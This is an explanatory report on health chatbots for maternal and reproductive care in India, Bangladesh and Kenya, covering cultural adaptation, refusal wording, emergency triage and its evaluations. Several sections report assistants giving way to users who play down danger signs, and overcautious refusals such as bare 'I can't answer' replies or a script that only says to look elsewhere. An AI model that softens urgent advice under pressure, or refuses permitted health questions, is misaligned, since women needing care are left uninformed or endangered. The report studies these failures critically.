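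A user's faith can change which options an assistant should present first. When a user asked what to do if her religion forbade surgery, the Mumbai chatbot suggested condoms, pills and other methods that need no operation, and warned that some natural methods are less effective. This answer was good because it respected her religious limit and kept the facts intact. The chatbot did worse when someone asked about family planning for Muslims. It listed sterilisation among the methods that Islam permits, but Muslim scholars disagree about this and many forbid it. A health assistant should explain which methods are reversible and leave the religious ruling to someone the user trusts.

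Users sometimes ask a real medical question in terms of a belief about the body. Many Pakistanis describe foods and medicines as "hot" or "cold" according to their supposed effect on the body. A user in Lahore asked whether her dental medicine was "warm" and so had made her bleed more. The chatbot interpreted this as a question about temperature and told her that medicines are not warm. It could have said, "Some medicines can make bleeding heavier, and people may call these 'hot'. Which one are you taking?" Standard tests may give no credit for answers that fit local beliefs in this way, and *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) examines how benchmarks misjudge locally suitable answers on reproductive health.

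### When custom conflicts with health or rights

Deva and colleagues propose a rule for such conflicts. The assistant should leave harmless customs alone, present the evidence against harmful ones without insulting anybody, and use helpful ones to encourage good care. In every case, it should also suggest talking to a community leader and a doctor.

This is a sensible start, but a custom that is harmless in itself can still do harm through what it replaces. Some women avoid eggs and meat during their periods because they believe these "hot" foods worsen bleeding. Skipping them for a day does not matter, but a woman who is already anaemic from heavy periods needs the iron. Advising users to consult a community leader is also risky as a general rule. During the Bangladeshi group discussions, two women dragged their relatives out and accused the researcher of making local girls shameless. A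 girl who asks about contraception should decide for herself whom to tell.

It helps to separate the wording of a reply (including its euphemisms, degree of politeness, examples and order of options) from its substance (the facts, the user's choices, how soon she needs care, and her right to decide). To check that an adapted reply differs only in wording, a deployer can translate it back and ask a clinician whether a woman who read it would know as much, and have as many choices, as one who read the original.

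Making a reply more polite can remove information the user needs. A health professional at Myna objected to a reply about contraceptive sponges because "daala jata hai" ("is put in") sounded too explicit, and preferred "istemal" ("use"). "Used in the vagina" still tells a woman where the sponge goes, but if a later edit also removed "vagina", she would no longer know how to use it.

**Contraception before marriage.** One Bangladeshi group objected when a health worker recommended menstrual cups, because they believed nothing should enter the vagina of an unmarried girl. An assistant can respect this, since pads and clean, dry cloth are also safe. It can't do the same for a wish to keep unmarried women ignorant of contraception, because the information has no harmless substitute. It should give an unmarried woman the same facts as a married one. It can acknowledge that the subject is hard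 to discuss. It shouldn't ask whether she is married unless the answer would change the medical advice.

**Child marriage.** A user in Mumbai asked whether a 15-year-old girl can do family planning. The chatbot said yes, remarked that education matters most at that age, and suggested condoms or pills and a consultation. Deva and colleagues regard its failure to mention the law as a critical gap, since the age of consent in India is 18. But saying only that sex at 15 is illegal could frighten away a girl whose family has already married her off. The reply should start with the contraceptive facts, then say that the law is there to protect her and name a child-protection service. If the programme's staff would have to report her case, the assistant should tell her before she gives her name. If a parent is asking because of a planned wedding, the assistant should say plainly that the marriage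 would be illegal and that pregnancy is riskier at 15 than in adulthood. It should not present early marriage as a family's choice.

**The wish for a son.** Another user wanted only a boy and asked how to have one. The chatbot correctly replied that no reliable method exists. It could have added that the herbal remedies sold for this purpose, which some pregnant women in north India take, may harm the baby. It could also have said that the father's sperm determines the sex, which matters because families often blame the mother. One Bangladeshi woman told Sultana and colleagues that her mother-in-law had demanded a divorce when she was expecting a second girl. Her family then arranged an abortion at home, which injured her. MATRI's prompt forbids the model to say anything about the sex of the foetus. A model that took this literally would also have to withhold the facts about herbal remedies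 and the father's sperm, although the law only stops clinics from revealing the sex.

**Violence at home.** A woman whose husband was not living with her asked the Mumbai chatbot whether she should get a divorce. It advised the couple to talk openly, without asking what had happened. If he had beaten her, that advice could have put her in danger. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Sharma, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) offers a better standard. Experts in that study graded answers to more than 14,000 questions in Nepali, and classed as unsafe any reply that told a victim of violence to stay silent. They called a reply culturally inappropriate if, for example, it recommended a contraceptive that people can't buy in Nepal. Under these definitions, respecting a culture means giving advice that people can use, and doesn't justify telling a woman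 to put up with violence.

Only 35.1% of the answers in that study met every standard. This figure is weak evidence about the safety of current assistants, because the study tested GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and an answer could also fail for being too long.

### Three replies to one question

One woman in the Mumbai logs asked, "Adrak ka juice peene se kya abortion hota hai?" ("Does drinking ginger juice cause abortion?"). These women also used "abortion" to mean miscarriage, so she may have wanted to end a pregnancy or been afraid of losing one. The replies below are invented, and a real reply would need to give the local clinic's actual hours and fees.

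| Type of reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't answer questions about abortion." |
| Refusal with a next step | "I can't answer questions about abortion. The nurse at your health centre can. She is there on weekday mornings, and it is free." |
| Partial answer | "Here is the answer to your question. Ginger tea is not known to cause a miscarriage, and ginger juice will not end a pregnancy. If you are pregnant and don't want to be, see the nurse at your health centre this week. It is safer early. I can't tell you which tablets to take, because that depends on how many weeks it has been. If you are bleeding a lot, or have a fever or bad belly pain, go now." |

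After the bare refusal, a woman who wants to end a pregnancy may keep drinking ginger juice for weeks, and a woman who fears a miscarriage is still afraid. The refusal with a next step helps the first woman if she can get to the clinic, but it sends the second on an unnecessary journey because she drank a cup of tea. The partial answer helps both women and would take about half a minute to hear on a voice call, which is long but probably worth it here.

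Users also seem to prefer partial answers to flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people recruited online prewritten replies to requests that might or might not be harmful, such as one for classic jokes. Partial answers reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. But the researchers defined a partial answer as a deliberately vague reply that seems cooperative and doesn't state that it is declining anything. Participants also liked full answers best, even when the researchers had given them a harmful motive for asking, so a deployer can't use their ratings to judge what is safe.

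A health assistant that leaves out part of an answer should say which part and why, as the sentence about tablets does. A vague reply to the ginger question might say that ginger affects the body in many ways and that pregnancy is a delicate time. The user might find this pleasant, but it would teach her nothing, and she wouldn't realise that the assistant had held anything back.

### Dimagi's script for urgent and sensitive topics

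Dimagi's sample prompt, the one that also tells chatbots not to mention being an AI, includes a script for "urgent or sensitive topics". The chatbot should tell the user, in a sympathetic tone, that it may not be able to give appropriate support and that it would be in her best interest "to look for help elsewhere". It should then say that she can carry on with the chatbot's own subject, and that it understands if she doesn't feel like it.

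The script has some merits. It is kindly worded and clear about the chatbot's limits, and it stops a chatbot built to teach breastfeeding from improvising advice on suicide. Dimagi also presents it as a suggestion for organisations to adapt and test.

As a reply to a real user, though, it has serious faults. It treats urgent and sensitive topics alike, so a woman bleeding heavily gets the same answer as a woman curious about condoms. It uses the word "elsewhere" without giving a place, a phone number or a time. A user who has already tried everywhere else would be no better off, and on Gringras's scale the reply could score a 3. In an emergency, the offer to continue also wrongly suggests that a breastfeeding lesson is a reasonable next step. A companion instruction makes this worse by telling the chatbot to stay on its subject even if the user says she needs help with something else.

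Refusals also affect what users do afterwards. A woman who has taken weeks to find the courage to ask about abuse may not ask again if the assistant refuses. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which studied how users and mental health professionals see refusals in chats about mental health, recommends keeping limits in ways that don't add to distress or cut off routes to care.

A deployer should split Dimagi's script into one rule for urgent messages and another for sensitive ones. For urgent messages, the software should send a fixed reply that tells the user where to go and when, without steering her back to the lesson. For sensitive ones, the prompt could say: "If the user asks about sex, contraception, abortion or violence, answer from the approved documents. If they don't cover the question, say so, and name the service on the list below that can help. Never just tell her to look elsewhere.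 Let her know that she can ask you more." A question about abortion or violence can also be an emergency, so the software has to check for urgency first.

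## How should the assistant decide that a message is urgent?

To check for urgency first, the software has to judge how ill someone is from a sentence or two. Hospital triage scales don't help much, because they are designed for nurses who can see the patient. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a system that sorts health messages in Kinyarwanda. The system's specification named the WHO's manual on emergency triage for children as the basis for its three levels of urgency. But the manual's method requires staff to examine each child on arrival, and the words "phone" and "SMS" do not occur in its 83 pages. Nurses have triaged patients by telephone for decades, but they can ask questions, while the software often has only one message. Deployers therefore write their own rules. MATRI's developers have published theirs in unusual detail.

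### From message to reply in MATRI

1. The software works out whether the message is about a pregnant woman, a woman who has given birth, or a newborn. It uses the week of pregnancy if the platform has it on record, and otherwise looks for phrases such as "trimester" or "since delivery", with pregnancy as the default.
2. It searches for explicit danger patterns. Six groups of patterns count as emergencies: suicidal thoughts, violence at home, heavy bleeding, seizures, chest pain or breathlessness, and warning signs of high blood pressure. Four groups call for same-day care: breast infection, reduced movement of the baby, urinary infection with fever, and an infected wound.
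3. If no pattern matches, it compares an English translation of the message with 22 descriptions of emergencies. A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the software calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A similarity of at least 0.50 means an emergency, and one of at least 0.30 means same-day care.
4. In an emergency, the software sends a template reply and nothing else. A second keyword search chooses between the medical, suicide and domestic violence templates.
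5. All other messages go on to retrieval and generation. The second check, on the model's own urgency label, can raise the level of urgency but not lower it. Same-day replies combine a template with the generated answer.

Fixed patterns are predictable, but they can miss emergencies. MATRI ignores a pattern if a word such as "not", "no" or "without" occurs in the 50 characters before it, so that "no heavy bleeding" does not raise an alarm. As described, the rule would also ignore the pattern in "My husband is not home and I have heavy bleeding", and this message would be flagged only if a later step caught it.

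The published examples of danger patterns are all in English, and the software applies them to the user's original message. Hindi and Assamese messages probably depend more on the comparison with the 22 descriptions, which uses a translation. In testing, that comparison seems to have filled the gap. MATRI escalated 36 of 150 English messages, 31 Hindi ones and 36 Assamese ones before generating a response.

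### What the test found

For this test, experts designed 150 patient profiles and assigned each an urgency level. The developers produced one message from each profile for each of the three languages, 450 in total. Jha and colleagues report that MATRI escalated 239 of the 270 urgent messages, a recall of 88.5%. It also escalated 24 of the 180 routine messages, so its precision was 90.9%. Some of the counts in this table are derived from the published percentages.

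| | English | Hindi | Assamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages escalated, out of 90 | 82 | 80 | 77 |
| Immediate emergencies missed, out of 45 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Immediate emergencies given only same-day advice, out of 45 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Routine messages escalated, out of 60 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

MATRI escalated 131 of the 135 immediate emergencies (97%) but only 108 of the 135 same-day cases (80%). Seizures and heavy bleeding are easier to recognise than a wound that is starting to smell.

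These figures count any escalation as a success, even at the wrong level. MATRI gave the right reply to 117 of the 135 immediate emergencies and gave another 14 only same-day advice. It did much worse on same-day cases. Jha and colleagues report that MATRI chose the right level for 66.4% of all messages, which implies that only 26 of the 135 same-day cases got same-day advice. Another 82 got the emergency reply, and 27 got no escalation. A woman with a breast infection might therefore hire a car at once when she could have safely waited for the afternoon bus.

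The results for immediate emergencies are encouraging but not conclusive. The same profiles were used for all three languages, so the 135 emergencies are 45 cases, each in three languages. Even with no misses among the 45 English messages, the true miss rate could be about 6%. Real users may also leave out the symptom that an expert would put in a profile. In early tests, the English-only templates could make even a correct escalation unreadable.

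The fixed rules account for only part of these results, since most escalations came from the second check, which depends on the model's label. A deployer who changes the model, as MATRI's developers did for the pilot, needs to repeat the triage test even if the rules stay the same.

MATRI also processed 781 real questions and answered 17 of them with a template. Three experts reviewed these 17 decisions. They approved 15, including all four emergency escalations, and judged the other two to be overcautious refusals. The review did not cover the other 764 questions, so it could not find missed emergencies.

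### Written rules and the model's own judgement

Noora Health, a charity that supports families after hospital stays in India, has tested how much the written rules matter. Its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, and software flags the urgent ones. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of that software on 427 real messages, 147 of them emergencies.

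In the original version, a language model decided using a list of danger signs and caught 56.5% of emergencies. Clinicians then wrote out the decisions they make in practice as 231 rules, many of which depend on combinations of factors. For example, burning urination in pregnancy is an emergency only with fever. With these rules instead of the list, the same model caught 83.7% of emergencies, but it also raised more false alarms, and precision fell from 65.4% to 58.6%.

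In the version Noora now uses, the language model only identifies symptoms and circumstances, and a separate program applies the rules. This version caught 81.0% of emergencies with a precision of 62.0%, which is too close to the previous result to tell which version is better. So the gain came from writing the rules down, and it hardly mattered whether the model or the program applied them.

The separate program does make mistakes easier to trace. When it missed a pregnant woman whose blood pressure was 167, clinicians could see that they needed to widen the rule, which covered only women already registered as high-risk. In another case, the model recorded a question about swelling on an unborn baby's lungs as breathlessness in the mother, which raised a false alarm that no change to the rules would have prevented.

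Clinicians have added 48 rules since the launch in June 2026. Jagga and colleagues see it as an advantage that clinicians can add rules without repeating a costly evaluation. That seems too optimistic, because a rule can be too broad. One of Noora's rules treated any prolonged bleeding after birth as an emergency and caused a false alarm. Testing new rules on old labelled messages would take little effort and would catch some of these mistakes.

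Models can also miss emergencies by labelling the messages as unclear. In tests by Khullar and colleagues, the four best models of 2025 recognised only 65–68% of emergencies on average. When users wrote Indian languages in Latin letters, the models labelled 19.4% of emergencies as having insufficient information, compared with 11.9% in the native scripts. A deployer who treats "insufficient information" as "not urgent" would miss all of these emergencies.

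Khullar and colleagues had the models reassess only the messages with this label, after rewriting them in their native script. GPT-4o's recall for emergency messages written in Latin letters rose from 64.3% to 69.3%. When they applied the same procedure to every message, its recall fell to 51.7%. A second assessment is therefore worthwhile for unclear messages, but it shouldn't be able to downgrade a message that the first assessment marked as urgent.

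### How likely must an emergency be?

Khullar and colleagues instruct the model to prefer "emergency" when in doubt. Almost every message leaves some doubt, so a deployer has to decide how much doubt is enough to treat a message as an emergency.

Let *p* be the chance that a message is an emergency, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the assistant escalates, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Escalating is better when

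*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the standard machine-learning principle of choosing the prediction with the lowest expected loss. If missing an urgent message is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the assistant should treat a message as urgent when the probability that it is urgent is at least 1/20, or 5%. The threshold is 20% if a miss is four times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

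People's choices can reveal how many wasted journeys they consider as bad as one missed emergency, even though few could say offhand. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A deployer could ask women a similar question: "Of 20 women with this problem, one is in danger. Would you go to the clinic today?" Varying the numbers would show roughly where their threshold lies.

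MATRI's cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.30 measure how similar two texts are, so they can't be used directly as thresholds for the probability of an emergency. "My sister bled heavily last year, will I?" might closely resemble a description of an emergency even though nobody is bleeding. To find out how likely an emergency is at a given cut-off, clinicians can label real messages that score close to it. If 12% of the messages scoring around 0.30 turn out to be urgent and the deployer has chosen a threshold of 5%, the cut-off is too high and the software is failing to escalate messages that it should.

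### Why most alarms may be false

In MATRI's test, 60% of the messages were urgent. Real users also ask about food, sleep and appointments, so the share in daily use will be much lower. If it is 5%, 1,000 messages would include 50 urgent ones and 950 routine ones. With the error rates from the test, MATRI would escalate about 44 of the urgent messages (88.5% of 50) and about 127 of the routine ones (13.3% of 950). Precision would fall from 91% to about 26%.

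| Share of messages that are urgent | True alarms per 1,000 messages | False alarms | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (as in the test) | 531 | 53 | 69 | 91% |
| 15% | 133 | 113 | 17 | 54% |
| 5% | 44 | 127 | 6 | 26% |
| 1% | 9 | 132 | 1 | 6% |

A precision of 26% may be acceptable. It means that an escalated message would have a 26% chance of being urgent, well above the 5% threshold, while a message that MATRI did not flag would have a chance of about 0.7%. Compared with never escalating, the 44 true alarms are worth the 127 false ones if a miss is at least three times as bad as a false alarm.

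The formula treats each message separately, so it omits the loss of trust that false alarms cause. If three in four women who make the journey learn that they could have stayed at home, they will tell their neighbours, some of whom will ignore the next alarm. *F* should include that loss as well as the bus fare.

The example also assumes that the error rates stay the same outside the test, which they may not. Noora's software flagged about 26% of the routine messages in its test but only 18.7% of all 152,421 messages in live use, so everyday routine messages must be easier to recognise than those in the test. Nurses rejected 17.8% of the live flags, which suggests a precision of 82%, compared with 62% in the test. Easier messages may explain part of the improvement. But busy nurses may also leave some wrong flags uncorrected, and Jagga and colleagues do not treat the nurses' corrections as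 definitive.

A deployer should therefore have clinicians label a random sample of its own messages, including ones the software did not flag, rather than rely on either 26% or 82%. If 5% are urgent, the clinicians would have to read about 1,000 messages to find 50 emergencies. That is a lot of work, but without it the deployer can't estimate how many emergencies the software misses.

### Distance, wages and weak clinics

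Distance raises both *F* and *M*, so it isn't by itself a reason for an assistant to escalate less readily in remote places. The simulated users in *SIM-UT*, based on real conversations, resist going for care because of the cost or a lost day's work. But the Rockefeller Foundation reports that about 70% of pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya live in rural areas, and that delays in seeking care cause about a third of maternal deaths.

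Some invented numbers show how these effects interact. Start with *F* = 1 and *M* = 19, which gives a threshold of 5%.

- If a long journey triples the cost of a false alarm, the threshold rises to 3/22, or about 14%.
- If the distance also doubles the harm from a late start, the threshold falls back to 3/41, or about 7%.
- If the journey is short but the clinic can prevent only half of the harm, *M* is 9.5 and the threshold is about 10%.

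*M* is the harm that timely treatment would have prevented, so it is smaller when a clinic has no staff or equipment. Following the formula would then mean sending fewer people to that clinic, but it is usually better to send them somewhere that can treat them. A woman with heavy bleeding needs a hospital that can give blood, even if a health post is closer.

Even an open clinic may not examine her properly. ARMMAN's *How a chatbot builds women's agency* cites an average consultation of 3.8 minutes in India, and Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care* describes similarly brief visits in Kenya. A woman who says only that her phone told her to come may leave before anyone measures her blood pressure. The reply should tell her what to ask for, such as "Ask them to check your blood pressure today."

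False alarms can do much less harm if a nurse reviews them. Noora's software does not reply to patients, so a false alarm takes up a nurse's time but need not send anyone on a journey. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan charity, runs an SMS service called PROMPTS for pregnant women and new mothers. The charity's *Helpdesk Stories* explains that when the software flags a warning sign, the helpdesk can speak to the woman within an hour and refer her for urgent care if she needs it. A service like this can set a low threshold for alerting a nurse and a higher one for telling the woman to travel.

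But nurses have limited time. PROMPTS gets 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day and passes about 30% of them, the urgent or complex ones, to about a dozen nurses, which is 250 to 300 questions each. If a deployer lowers the threshold for alerts too far, real emergencies will wait in a longer queue. For the most obvious danger signs, such as a seizure or heavy bleeding, the software should tell the woman to seek care at once and alert a nurse at the same time.

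### Three rules for a baby that moves less

A baby that moves less than usual late in pregnancy may be short of oxygen, though most turn out to be well. MATRI grades reduced movement as a same-day problem. Noora's rules make it an emergency in the second and third trimesters but not in the first, when it is too early to feel the baby move. The Kenyan assistant in *SIM-UT*, which the company Cliniva built to coach women with diabetes, tells a user that "Decreased movement for a whole day at 32 weeks is an emergency." (Whether it keeps to that when she argues is a separate problem.)

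Part of this disagreement arises because Noora has only two levels, so its clinicians had to put same-day problems in one or the other. The Kenyan reply was also about a full day of reduced movement, whereas MATRI's published example is "Baby moving less than usual".

MATRI's rules also conflict on absent movement. Its same-day pattern for reduced movement includes "baby not moving", so the first check gives a woman who feels no movement the same grade as one who feels a little less than usual. Once that pattern matches, the software skips the comparison with the 22 emergencies. But the language model's prompt lists absent movement as an emergency, so the reply to a woman who feels no movement depends on whether the model follows its prompt and corrects the first check.

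Cliniva's assistant had a similar fault. Its prompt defined certain symptoms in pregnancy as emergencies, but the router's emergency criteria did not mention pregnancy, so some of these cases went to a slower review by a clinician. Changing the prompt did not fix this, and the developers had to correct the router. A deployer should keep one list of danger signs and generate both the router's rules and the prompt from it.

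Even a consistent rule fails if the software doesn't recognise the symptom. In Kenya, a pregnant woman may write "my baby is not playing" when she cannot feel the baby move. According to Fast Forward's interview with a leader of Jacaranda Health, *Sathy Rajasekharan is Transforming Maternal Healthcare With AI*, a model without local training often mistakes this for a question about a newborn's development.

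The threshold formula can help to choose between "today" and "now". The woman will travel in either case, so only the extra burden of leaving now matters. Suppose that she writes in the evening, that a taxi at night is two units worse for her than a bus in the morning, and that waiting would do 100 units of harm if the baby is in danger. She should leave now if the chance of danger is above 2/102, or about 2%. In a town with a maternity ward that is open all night, leaving now adds almost no burden, so the threshold is close to zero. These numbers are invented too, but the harm from waiting may be a stillbirth, so an emergency grade looks like the safer default unless the journey is very hard or the risk is very low.

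"Same-day" is also a poor instruction when a message arrives at nine in the evening. A rule for reduced fetal movement should state the week of pregnancy from which it applies, how many hours the woman can wait, and what kind of facility can check the baby. Readers could then tell whether two deployers disagree or only use different labels.

Some disagreement will remain. Noora's two clinicians worked for the same organisation and saw the same information about each patient, but agreed on only 83% of the messages. In Kenya, Cliniva's assistant sent a case of vaginal bleeding to a clinician for review instead of treating it as an emergency. The evaluators graded this as one level too low, and Cliniva's clinical lead called it "a miss".

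## What must happen after the assistant tells someone to seek care?

An emergency reply only helps if the person acts on it, and many people will answer with a reason not to go, such as fear, lack of money or the loss of a day's work. Minimisation is when a user plays down a symptom without giving new clinical information, as in "it's only a little blood". De-escalation is when the assistant withdraws or softens an escalation it has already given. An assistant can grade a woman's first message correctly and still wrongly de-escalate a few messages later.

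### Assistants that gave way

*SIM-UT* looked for this problem in its three WhatsApp assistants. One, from the hearX Foundation in South Africa, helps teachers and parents recognise hearing loss in children. Cliniva's diabetes coach in Kenya also serves pregnant women. Respira Health's assistant in India decides who can safely join an eight-week exercise programme for people with lung problems.

The researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, play the users. Each simulated user had a persona with lasting traits, such as writing style and income, and a scenario describing the immediate situation. In one scenario, a child with an ear infection now has a fever and a stiff neck, and the parent can't afford a day off. Local staff compared the personas with real conversations. Simulated users tend to be too cooperative, so the researchers wrote resistance into the scenarios. Each conversation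 ran for up to ten turns, and the same Claude model then graded it against criteria set by local experts. Each of the three assistants ran on MedGemma and on either ChatGPT or Claude, and together they produced 5,970 turns.

The assistants recognised emergencies early in the conversation but later reassured the users. A woman 32 weeks pregnant, whose baby was moving less, wrote that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot. The Kenyan assistant agreed that this "can be normal". It told another woman, who was bleeding at 18 weeks, that light spotting after sex was usually not a problem, and the conversation ended. In South Africa, a child with an ear infection had developed a headache and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of meningitis. When the mother said the light bothered him less, the assistant called it "wonderful news" that the infection could be clearing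 up.

In Kenya, the assistant at first kept advising users to seek care in only two of the nine scenarios in which they played down their symptoms. After the developers changed the prompt and the surrounding software, it did so in all nine, on both models. The woman who was 32 weeks pregnant now got the same emergency advice for seven turns.

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The number of Kenyan scenarios grew from 15 to 55 over four rounds, so the rounds are not directly comparable. In the first three, a fault let each simulated user inherit the previous one's conversation. The developers also revised the assistant in response to the failures they found, so its later success is weaker evidence of how it would handle new arguments. The lead authors work for UserTrace, which offers the testing tool and benefits if the tool seems to find and fix serious faults.

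One repaired case was still unsafe. The South African assistant refused seven times to agree that the child could wait until morning, but its strongest advice to the mother was to visit a "clinic or pharmacy soon". A child with possible meningitis needs a hospital immediately. Tests should therefore check both that the assistant refuses to agree with the user and that it keeps giving the right level of urgency.

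The Indian assistant made a different kind of mistake. It wrongly admitted four people to the exercise programme in the first round, but none in the second. When it ran on MedGemma, it often missed qualifying phrases in Hindi, such as "doctor ne rest karne ko kaha" ("the doctor told me to rest").

*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) found the same tendency to give way in 20 models. It used 600 scripted conversations in which a user defends an unsafe belief over five turns. The user asks a question, cites personal experience, then friends and family, then an article or video, and finally demands agreement. The models supported the unsafe belief in 5.9% of their first replies, 58.5% of their second and 75.7% of their last. The largest jump came when the user cited personal experience, as a mother of three is likely to do ("I had this last time and it was fine").

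Of the conversations about whether to seek care, 91% contained at least one unsafe reply. Instructing the models to resist pressure reduced unsafe replies across all topics from 58.0% to 43.9%, so a prompt alone is weak protection. Most of the models tested were small or old, and the strongest current models, which may do better, were not included. The best performer, GPT-5.4-Mini, still gave way to pressure at least once in half of its conversations.

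Reassurance in the opening message seems to do less damage. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, added comments in which relatives or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the advice changed 13.3% of the time with such a comment and 3.3% without. About half of these changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the advice stayed within the range physicians accepted. But the test allowed only one reply, so it can't show what happens when a user keeps arguing. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also criticises the test for banning clarifying questions.

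### When the user is right

Forbidding all de-escalation would be the simplest remedy, but real users are sometimes right. The speech software may have misheard a symptom, or a woman worried that she can't feel her baby move may turn out to be 12 weeks pregnant, when it is too early to feel anything. An assistant that never de-escalated would still do very well on *MedPRESS*, because the user there is always wrong.

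*SIM-UT* counts it as a success when the Kenyan assistant stuck to its advice even though the user's midwife disagreed. That judgement is right if the midwife only said that it was probably fine, but if she had examined the woman an hour earlier and listened to the baby's heartbeat, she had more information than the assistant did.

When a user adds a new fact after being told to seek care, a workable test is to apply the written danger-sign rules again as if that fact had been in the first message. If the rules give the same level of urgency, the advice stays the same. For example, the advice for bleeding at 18 weeks doesn't change if the user adds "It has stopped", but the advice for a baby that isn't moving does change if she adds "I'm 12 weeks, not 32". The software should apply the rules itself instead of using the model to assess whether the user's reply is persuasive.

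For the most dangerous signs, such as a seizure or heavy bleeding, only a clinician should lower the urgency level. A frightened user may change their description of the symptoms to get a different answer. For example, a woman who sees that "heavy" triggered the warning can easily write "light" in her next message.

### Failures outside the model

The software around the model caused several of the Kenyan failures, though they looked like the model changing its answer. New instructions in the prompt did not fix them.

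The software ended a session when the user wrote something like "thanks" or "sawa" (Swahili for "okay"), even if a safety concern was still open. In one case, the assistant had just warned a woman about high blood pressure after a birth, and her next polite reply ended the session. A woman who replies "sawa" has read the message but may not be on her way to care. The developers changed the software so that it can't close a session while a serious concern is unresolved.

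When the assistant referred a case to a clinician for review, the software also ended the session and returned the user to the main menu. One simulated user then wrote of "voices telling me to harm the baby", and the message went to the menu instead of the assistant or a person. Such voices can be a sign of postpartum psychosis, an emergency for both mother and child. The software now saves the concern, notifies the clinical team and puts the conversation in a queue for a human. The assistant can resume afterwards, with the concern still marked as open.

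The routing rules no longer matched the prompt, so some pregnancy emergencies went to a clinician's slower review. The developers made the two sets of rules consistent again and listed the danger signs that must never take the slower route.

The fault that mixed up the test conversations carried one user's history over to the next, so the assistant addressed a farmer as a new mother. A shared phone could have the same effect in real use. The developers solved this problem by limiting the assistant's memory to a single session, but the assistant could then forget an unresolved emergency when the session ends. An unresolved concern therefore needs its own record that identifies the patient.

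In a transcript, all of these faults look like errors by the model. A deployer who reads only transcripts may keep rewriting the prompt while the router goes on closing conversations, so the logs should also record each routing action, such as "session closed" or "sent to clinician".

### How many urgent messages can a helpdesk handle?

Cliniva's repaired assistant passes urgent concerns to people, so its safety depends on how quickly they respond. Jacaranda Health's SMS service, PROMPTS, does the same on a large scale. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that the service now receives 15,000 questions a day. The software flags about 7% as potentially urgent and sends them straight to a special queue, where a nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and call her. A team of 18 nurses covers day and night.

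Seven per cent of 15,000 is 1,050 messages a day. If each nurse works five eight-hour shifts a week, about 13 work on any given day and about four are on duty at any moment. Each would get about 82 urgent messages per shift, or one every six minutes. The nurses also audit the software's replies and answer other questions, so they have less than six minutes for each woman.

When staff are this busy, a small change in the threshold can have a large effect. The table assumes that four nurses are always on duty, messages arrive at random, and each message takes five minutes on average. The waits come from a standard queueing formula, not from Jacaranda's records.

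| Share of messages flagged | Flagged per day | Average wait for a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 900 | 3 minutes |
| 7% | 1,050 | 11 minutes |
| 8% | 1,200 | The queue keeps growing |

Suppose that lowering the urgency threshold would flag 8% of messages instead of 7%, and that the 150 extra messages would include three emergencies. A 2% chance of an emergency might justify an alert if nurses had time to spare, but with these staff, the extra alerts would delay help for everyone already waiting. The harm assigned to a false alarm when setting the threshold must therefore include the delay to other patients.

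If PROMPTS flagged messages as often as the Noora Health software described by Jagga and colleagues, its nurses would get about 2,800 flagged messages a day. At five minutes each, these would keep almost ten nurses busy around the clock, which requires a staff of about 40.

A deployer with fewer nurses can still set a low threshold if it orders the queue by danger instead of arrival time, so that a seizure comes before swollen feet, and immediately sends a template reply, so that nobody waits for a nurse before leaving for hospital. Jacaranda has been wary of automated replies to urgent messages. Its technology director says in Citizen Digital's *PROMPTS* that "we do not want AI talking to them", so the software drafts a reply and the helpdesk decides what to do. This concern is a good reason not to send generated text, but a fixed reply written by clinicians carries much less risk.

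The nurses' calls can matter. Jacaranda Health (2024) describes a woman in Makueni County who was 36 weeks pregnant and had been spotting for two days when she texted PROMPTS. The helpdesk called and told her to go to the nearest facility. Staff there diagnosed a haemorrhage and performed an emergency caesarean, and both mother and baby survived. They could have died if an assistant had accepted "it's only spotting".

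It's harder to tell how often this happens. AI4D's *Revolutionizing Maternal Healthcare with AI* states that 90% of the high-risk cases PROMPTS flags receive timely hospital care. But some of those women would have gone anyway, and a randomised trial found no significant effect on care-seeking for danger signs. The 90% also excludes women whose urgent messages the software treated as routine. A policy researcher quoted by NPR asks whether anyone would catch such a mistake, and how quickly. Nurses could catch some by reading a daily sample of unflagged messages, if they have time after handling the urgent ones.

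### Obstacles are not minimisation

*SIM-UT* lists six arguments that a simulated Kenyan woman made after the assistant told her to go to hospital for bleeding at 18 weeks of pregnancy. Most questioned the danger, such as "I'm not in any pain", but one was that her partner was at work and wouldn't be home for a couple of hours. That is an obstacle to getting help, and it calls for a plan. The assistant handled it well, telling her to try to leave before he returned and to call a neighbour, a relative or a taxi.

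Her situation was fairly easy, though. She wrote that she could get a taxi, and she called the emergency department "A&E", which sounds more like the wording of a patient in Britain than of one in rural Kenya. None of *SIM-UT*'s three before-and-after cases involves a woman who can't afford the fare.

Hamilton, in *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, describes how Veronicah Nyiva developed a piercing headache, a fever and bleeding while at home with a newborn and two other children. The nearest hospital was two hours away by public transport. PROMPTS advised her to go, and a nurse later phoned to make sure she had been treated. A reply that only repeated "go to hospital now" would have been correct but would have left her to work out who would mind the children.

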